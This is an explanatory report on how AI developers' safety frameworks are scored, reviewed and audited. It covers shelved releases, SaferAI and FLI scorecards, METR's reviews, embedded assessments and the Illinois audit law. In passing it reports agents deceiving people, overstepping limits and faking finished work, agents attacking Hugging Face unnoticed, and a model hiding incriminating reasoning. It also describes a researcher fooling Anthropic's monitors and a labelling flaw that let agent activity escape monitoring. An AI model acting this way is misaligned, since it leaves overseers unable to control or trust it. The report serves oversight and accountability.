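In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

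The Preparedness Framework could have required this decision. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, it needed safeguards against acting on its own. OpenAI accepts evidence that a model reliably follows instructions as part of the case that those safeguards are sufficient, and more deception would have weakened that case. But OpenAI had said in August that it now required stronger evidence of alignment, under an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", so the model may have failed one of these newer requirements instead. If OpenAI's account is true, outsiders know that safety tests stopped the release, but not which requirement the model failed.

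On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its latest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it. He explained that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet at "the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic was also strengthening its internal monitoring and controls. Amodei said the delay could continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

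In Johnson's account, Amodei gives specific safety reasons for the delay but doesn't cite a clause of either Anthropic framework. In February, Anthropic had removed what Gallagher calls the core commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. So it delayed this model under a weaker framework than it had a year earlier. Its leaders evidently didn't need that promise to be cautious, but they were also freer to go ahead without it.

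Amodei may have had other motives too. In the same essay, he discussed slowing AI development through mandatory training pauses and said he wanted to show other companies that responsible practices were possible. These aims don't rule out a real worry about the model, but they make it harder to attribute the delay to the framework.

The link between framework and conduct is clearest for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced the pause in Astra work the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, so outsiders can identify the threshold, the finding and the action. But OpenAI also had good reason to tighten its security after the break-in a few weeks earlier, so it might have done much the same without a framework.

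When a delay is costly, it is easier to believe that the company was worried, but the cost doesn't show which rule, if any, the company was following. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Burdensome rules can also influence a company in ways that outsiders don't see. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. He didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if crossing a threshold means a long delay, a company has a reason to conclude that its model is just below that threshold. Watchdogs should look especially hard at such conclusions, because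 no delay will draw attention to them.

Developers could make it much easier to check how their frameworks affect their decisions. When OpenAI holds back a model, for example, it could publish the date of the decision, the test result that led to it and the clause it applied. These details would reveal little that could help an attacker.

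## Scoring the frameworks

While the Midas Project checks one promise at a time, scorecards compare whole frameworks or companies and give each a percentage or letter grade. This makes it easier to see which companies promise the most and whether promises are getting weaker, but every score depends on choices about what to count and how heavily to weight it.

### From a document to a percentage

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring), and governance. Within each dimension, SaferAI weighted the criteria by how important it thought they were.

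A framework can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on a criterion. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it gives decent information with important gaps. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider".

SaferAI counts only what is written in the framework and backs its scores with quotations. It gives no credit for system cards or research papers, so a company that tests carefully without promising to do so gets a low score. SaferAI included those documents in its 2024 ratings but came to think that counting them could favor large companies that publish a lot.

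| Company | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
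| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low partly because SaferAI compares a young industry with much older ones. A fairer target is a framework that combines the best-scoring promise any company has already made on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, and would include the yearly external audits promised by G42, an Emirati company, and the regular safety drills promised by NVIDIA. G42 placed third, but SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

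No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it hasn't already listed. None set a clear limit on how much risk it would accept. SaferAI's example of such a limit is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Without a clear limit, outsiders can't show that a company has taken more risk than it said it would accept.

### Working out one of Amazon's scores

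Amazon scored 21% for the transparency of its evaluation results. Sharing results with the people who need them counts for 85% of the available marks, and promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings counts for the other 15%.

On sharing, Amazon's framework commits it to publishing "information about" its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. It also mentions sharing findings with other AI companies. SaferAI gave this 25%, because information about an evaluation can be much less than the full results, and because Amazon described no process for telling the authorities when a model crosses a threshold. On non-interference, SaferAI found no relevant passage and gave 0%. The sum is:

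(85% × 25%) + (15% × 0%) = 21.25%, which rounds to 21%.

G42, Meta and xAI got the same two marks. All 12 companies scored zero for non-interference, so even Anthropic, which scored 90% for sharing, ended up with 77%.

Amazon's 21% for transparency of results has little effect on its total score. Transparency of results makes up a tenth of the monitoring score, which is half of the risk treatment score, which is a quarter of the total. The 21% therefore contributes about 0.27 points to Amazon's total of 18%, and full marks would have added less than one point more. Published results matter far more than this to someone trying to find out whether a company follows its framework, so the individual marks are much more useful to that reader than the ranking.

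### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

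The previous grades in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
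| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score dropped by only 0.03, from just above the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ to just below it. One passage of the new edition still gives the grade as C+. The institute had also added an expert to the panel and two indicators on current harms, so a change this small means very little, though xAI's loss of half a point is harder to dismiss.

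The overall grade is a poor measure of whether a company follows its framework, because it also depends on watermarking, military contracts and whistleblower policies. The grade for safety frameworks is more relevant, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- in that category without having published a framework. Reviewers gave them a little credit for their safety teams and for signing outside commitments.

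The survey may be the most useful part of the index because it can reveal facts that companies haven't published elsewhere. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing of its model related to internal use, answering that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess internal risks before broad internal use begins. Readers know about this problem only because OpenAI answered, and they still don't know whether its competitors are any better.

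### Did developers drop their promises to pause?

The institute's most serious finding about frameworks was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

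The texts of Anthropic's policies support the finding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) omits that sentence. It lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, and separately lists more ambitious measures for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

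For example, the 2025 version required that any model able to dramatically speed up AI progress have, at minimum, security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. The 2026 version recommends roughly that level of security to the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes ambitious security research but does not promise to meet that standard.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. GovAI points to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could relax if competitors didn't match it. It now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI's researchers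 disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company probably wouldn't have kept. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing protections, and worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adopting the new risk reports that came with Anthropic's change.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks in the index rose from C+ to B- over the period in which the company dropped the promise. The reviewers liked the framework's detail, its outside compliance reviews and its external reviews of risk reports. One of them also wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both views are reasonable, but a reader who saw only the grades would conclude that the framework had simply improved.

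The case against Google DeepMind is less clear. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework and finds that several promises became vaguer. In version 2.0, one threshold for AI research was a substantial acceleration of progress, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Unlike version 2.0, it also lets Google justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. These changes weaken the framework, though version 3.0 also covers more risks, including manipulation. But none of the passages SaferAI compared is a deleted promise to pause, so the comparison doesn't confirm the index reviewer's judgment that Google had "effectively voided" one.

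OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level and applied its Critical rules to Astra a month after the index came out, so "voided" would be wrong for OpenAI. The reviewers objected to a real but smaller weakness, the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

SaferAI found a clearer case of weakened commitments at xAI. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases and to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may notify" law enforcement, and it had dropped the commitment to outside testing. The final version also omitted specific capability thresholds from the draft, including cyber thresholds that Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them. But SaferAI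 found no published explanation for xAI's or Google's changes, whereas Anthropic explained its own at length. California's rule on justifying material changes should make unexplained changes rarer.

### Scoring disclosure and kept promises

Two other scorecards rate companies on what they have disclosed or done. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models, including training data, computing power and use. In its 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators, so the fall isn't only due to companies disclosing less. IBM's score also shows that this kind of openness has little to do with safety frameworks, since IBM isn't among the 12 companies whose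 frameworks SaferAI scored.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues came closer to a compliance check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had kept them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

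A company that has shown nothing gets a zero in that study, even though its security could be excellent. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by not grading weight security, because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues' approach is harsher, but it puts the burden of proof on the company that made the promise, which seems right.

OpenAI's 83% reflects how much public evidence there is that it kept some fairly modest promises, while its 33% from SaferAI reflects how far its framework falls short of what a nuclear operator might have to write down, so the two scores don't conflict.

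### How far to trust a score

SaferAI's percentages measure only what companies promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results, and SaferAI didn't lower its score. A company could raise its score by publishing promises it had no intention of keeping. SaferAI acknowledges this, and adds that it can't tell a well-designed process from a bad one if both are written down. The AI Safety Index does look at conduct, but its staff can't verify what companies tell them and have to assume that official reports are truthful.

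Graders can also disagree. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably removed some mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two people scoring separately would have agreed. At least one inconsistency remained, because SaferAI praises Google DeepMind in its summary for naming several safety councils in the company's framework, but elsewhere marks the company down for removing those names in version 3.0.

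Readers can find such problems because SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 marks. The Future of Life Institute publishes reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that they disagreed widely. Some reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

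Comparing scorecards shows roughly how much the method matters. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but the institute puts Google well ahead, as did AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard that gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Both SaferAI and the institute put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two scorecards aren't fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks.

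Developers can fairly object that the graders reward rigidity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. SaferAI accepts that flexible wording may be sensible while the science is immature. It answers that a framework can be a tool for the company's own learning or a promise that outsiders can enforce, and that current frameworks are better suited to learning. Enforceability matters more now that California can fine a company for breaking its framework.

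There is little evidence that low scores have changed what companies do. SaferAI cites research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, but one of the works it cites, presumably by mistake, is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian schoolchildren. A better sign that companies respond is that five leading ones answered the institute's survey in late 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called this a first. Five of nine companies answered the next survey, but xAI, which had answered the previous one, did not.

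Meta is the most promising case of a company responding to its grade. It published a more detailed framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. But legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and the United States, and these probably gave Meta enough reason to write a fuller framework regardless of its grade. The three leading companies, which received the most attention from graders, all scored slightly lower in July than in December.

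## Independent audits

The people who grade developers rely on what companies publish or choose to tell them. An outsider who could read a company's records and question its staff might settle disputes that watchdogs can raise but not resolve, such as whether OpenAI privately gave GPT-6 Astra a risk tier for loss of control. A few outsiders have had some of this access since 2025, but they have mostly used it to study how dangerous the models are. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to check whether large developers follow their frameworks.

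### Evaluations, compliance reviews and audits

In a third-party evaluation, an outside body tests a model, usually through the kind of interface customers use. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supplement its expertise. But an evaluator can find a dangerous ability without learning whether the developer ran the tests it had promised.

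In a compliance review, an outsider compares a company's conduct with its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company that follows a weak framework could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

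The word "audit" has no settled meaning in AI. Homewood and colleagues mostly reserve it for checks against legal duties, which tend to be more formal and give more confidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use it for any rigorous outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices that draws on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Under this definition, a thorough compliance review could be part of an audit, but testing a model through its public interface could not be an audit by itself.

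| Check | What the outsider examines | Usual access | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluation | A model's abilities, behavior or safeguards | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off | Test results |
| Compliance review | Whether the company follows its framework | Internal documents, records and staff | Whether the company kept each commitment, where the reviewer can tell |
| Audit | The company's claims and practices, compared with its framework, the law and industry standards | Extensive non-public information | A conclusion with a stated level of confidence |

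### How a compliance review works

A compliance review checks whether a developer has kept the commitments in its safety framework, such as a promise to test every major new model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. The first step is to choose a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm and find that none has everything the job needs. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling confidential information, but know little about advanced AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never done a compliance review when the paper was written. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that more ambitious reviews pair a Big Four firm with an evaluator.

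The reviewer then needs a standard. It could use the framework's text, but people may disagree about what counts as a "major" model or "wide" use. It could instead turn the promise into a list of controls that the company either has or lacks, such as a register of all models in internal use, a dated test report for each model, and a named person's approval before more staff get access. Or it could grade how well developed the company's testing process is, which would tell managers more about what to improve but make it less clear whether the company broke the promise.

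Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as policies and organization charts, shows what the company intends to do. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports, would show what the testers recorded. Operational evidence includes staff interviews, in which an engineer might mention that half the company was using the model a week before the tests ended. Technical evidence, such as access logs, could confirm this. A reviewer who saw only the policies would probably pass the company.

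The company also has to decide in advance who will see the result. It could publish nothing, acknowledge that a review took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. In Homewood and colleagues' most thorough version, reviews take place every 12 months, the public gets a summary, key stakeholders get the detailed results in private, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. In their "minimalist" version, an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence, and the company says publicly that a review happened but does not have to delay anything until it sees the findings. A minimalist review could cost little and be a sensible first attempt, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it.

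Vague promises are a problem for reviewers too. If a framework says that the company "may" consult outside experts, a reviewer can't report a breach when the company consults none. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment that is too unclear to check. If the company published that list, it would face pressure to make its wording more precise, whereas California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep it loose.

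### Four levels of assurance

Two audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how thoroughly the auditor investigated and what the auditor accepted without verification. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see these differences.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
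|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with the option of turning filters off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
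| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the auditors' own monitoring | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly several million dollars a year |

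The levels differ most in how auditors handle the possibility that the company is lying. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what staff tell them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they can investigate anything that worries them. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a rich and determined cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

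Higher levels also cover more of the company. An AAL-1 audit usually concerns one AI system, and its conclusion may not apply to the company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues warn about "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's well-protected flagship product and miss a riskier model that only staff or a few customers use. They also warn that a company may change its filters or give a model new tools after the audit, so they want each finding to lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold.

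In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing work AAL-1. They recommended that level for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on technology that didn't exist. They estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost roughly as much as California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53, so cost is a poor reason for a large developer to refuse one.

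### One promise at each level

One promise in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how the levels differ in practice. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company will keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The policy doesn't specify how to measure robustness. An auditor at any level would first have to choose a measure, such as the hours that skilled attackers need to find a trick that works on many forbidden requests.

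At AAL-1, the auditor could attack the current filters for three weeks and compare the results with Anthropic's records of attacks on the original ones. If the auditor broke the current filters in an afternoon and the originals had held for much longer, Anthropic would need to explain the difference. If the attacks failed, the auditor could report only that there was no obvious weakness. That conclusion would depend on Anthropic's assurances that the old records were complete and that customers got the same filters as the auditor.

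An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the original tests, which would show whether Anthropic had picked a flattering comparison. The auditor could also confirm that the tested system matched the one in use and read the records of who was exempt from the filters. Staff might explain that they had relaxed a filter because it was blocking too many harmless questions from biology students, which might be reasonable but could still break the promise.

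At AAL-3, the auditor would monitor continuously and would see if someone loosened the filters for a week or if one customer's version had no filters. AAL-4 would also protect against a company that ran strong filters when auditors were testing and weaker ones the rest of the time.

AAL-2 would probably be enough for most disputes over frameworks so far. In the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the Midas Project disagreed with OpenAI about whether a safeguard was required, but didn't accuse it of hiding a model. An AAL-2 auditor could have read the Safety Advisory Group's record of the decision and earlier drafts of the framework, if OpenAI had kept them, to see whether the company had always meant the rule to apply only to autonomous models.

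### Reviews of developers' risk reports

METR did most of the deepest outside work of 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. The same month, METR described the changes it had recommended to OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and how OpenAI had responded.

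A review from May 2026 is the clearest example of what access can add. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about how Claude Opus 4.6 was being used, that this model and its weaker ones posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) studied that section of the report along with non-public material, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and that the argument overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

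METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including from METR's own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Someone who read only that METR "agreed with the bottom-line conclusion" would not know this, so even an accurate verdict can mislead if it is published without the reasoning.

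The review also had some effect, as METR expected Anthropic to change the public report and wrote a second assessment to cover the changes. It had done the same in March for Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. But METR judged whether Anthropic's argument was sound, which is closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review, because Anthropic could have followed every step in its policy and still written a weak argument.

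### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March and concerned whole companies instead of single models. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It used its access to the companies' internal models and information about how staff used them.

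METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the investigation's three parts. To find out what the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. To learn what the agents might try to do, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports from the companies and its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

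For the third part, METR looked at whether the companies' safeguards would stop harmful actions. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, taking the place of an AI model and trying to get around the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

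METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for several days without the company's knowledge. The agents had started in an authorized test, so the case doesn't exactly match METR's description, but it supports METR's view that agents could act unnoticed for some time.

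Part of METR's reassurance depended on monitors being able to read a model's reasoning. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra put less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor did. This doesn't make METR's report wrong about the models of early 2026, but the report can't be assumed to apply to models released later that year.

The report went beyond AAL-1 by looking across several companies' internal use of AI. It fell short of AAL-2 because METR had limited time and depended on the companies for much of its information. It also assessed risk rather than compliance. The quality of a company's monitors doesn't show whether it kept its promises, because good monitors can still fall short of what a company promised, and some companies may have promised nothing about monitors.

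### Assessors inside the company

The three weeks at Anthropic were the first "embedded assessment" of an AI developer's internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal from GovAI and other researchers. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. This access helped METR find a flaw in how Anthropic labeled its agents' activity. Changing one setting made the system misclassify the activity, so it was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot the flaw.

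METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the second embedded assessment after the Hugging Face break-in. They spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They could ask staff how OpenAI had assembled its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set had limitations. But they couldn't question the main model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The volume of material also forced them to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their work could add to OpenAI's own account of the incident but not fully replace it.

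*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that this kind of work become continuous and cover at least three subjects:

- whether the company monitors its internal agents and acts on warnings
- whether agents can get around limits on what they may access
- whether models stay aligned throughout training and use

Assessors would have the same access as staff who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrassed it, and the assessors would say whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. One senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious problems would go to the board or a similar body.

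Having an assessor work at a company all year would suit compliance checks well. The assessor could see whether a promised test took place before staff started using a model, whereas a visitor six months later would have to reconstruct the order of events. The company would also find it harder to tidy up before an inspection.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both committed their companies to hosting such assessors, and Amodei has said the arrangement will be ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. But unless a law requires embedded assessments, each company can choose the assessors and the terms. One way the proposal mentions to manage legal and reputational risk is a clause that would let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. With such a clause, a developer could learn from the assessors that it had broken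 its framework and end the arrangement before anyone else found out.

### What Illinois will require

From January 2028, the Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with no option to withdraw. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that companies consider a trial audit before then to find problems early.

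The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act.

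The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. Published summaries of the law describe a broader audit. Levi and colleagues describe one of compliance with the act's obligations, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes one of compliance with the whole act.

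The same section requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The auditor must therefore judge both whether the framework covers the subjects the law lists and whether the company did what it promised. Illinois has, in effect, made a compliance review compulsory but not an adequacy review, so an auditor could give a good report to a company that fully followed a weak framework.

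The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", a term the act doesn't define. A company that filed one document a day late would presumably pass, but one that skipped a promised test on one model out of ten might pass or fail, depending on the model and the auditor. The auditor must also describe every material deviation, explain the reasons for it and recommend any improvements, which makes the overall verdict less important. These descriptions are the first place to check whether the company tested a particular model.

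The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, name the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. The act doesn't specify an assurance level, but these details would let readers estimate it. The act also doesn't expressly give the auditor access to models or a right to interview staff, though an auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary.

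The developer must post a short summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, under rules like California's. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows the developer to redact what they see. If the attorney general suspected that a developer had redacted evidence of a broken commitment, the state might see the full report only during a lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

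The act sets a deadline for publishing an audit after the developer receives it, but none for finishing the audit. An auditor hired in late 2028 might not report until well into 2029, and by then the developer could have replaced every model the audit covered.

### Who pays the auditor

A developer that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different auditor the next year. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients and may therefore be too lenient, especially if they are small firms that depend on one customer. An auditor that also sells the company consulting or model evaluations has a further reason to be lenient. Auditors do have a reputation to protect, since a company gains little from the approval of a firm that nobody trusts, but this hasn't always been enough to prevent leniency.

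The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed the risk of auditors having other financial ties to the companies they audit. Enron had hidden its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the most respected accounting firms in the world, had also earned large fees from it for consulting. In 2002, the US Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to listed companies they audited, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. It also barred senior audit staff from taking senior financial jobs at a client within one year of working on its audit, a rule that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites as a model.

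Illinois has adopted only part of this lesson. Its ban on financial interests would clearly stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it may not cover a separate consulting contract. The act has no waiting period for staff who move between auditor and developer, and no body that inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the accounting board, that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. At AAL-3, they would also have someone other than the audited company pay the auditor.

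METR avoids the problem of fees by not accepting payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to models and let it use them for free, including for some of its own research and engineering. METR would lose much of its ability to do this work if the companies stopped cooperating, which gives it some reason to be lenient. Still, its verdict on Anthropic's survey suggests that it is willing to criticize a company it depends on.

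### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

METR took part in every review and embedded assessment described above, which shows how few organizations can do the work. It can't audit every large developer each year and also continue its research. The Illinois law allows a partial solution by letting auditors contract with technical experts. An accounting firm could check dates, approvals and records, while specialists judged whether a test was a reasonable measure of what the company claimed. The year or so left before the duty begins should help, but leading AI developers often want to hire the experts who are good enough to audit them.

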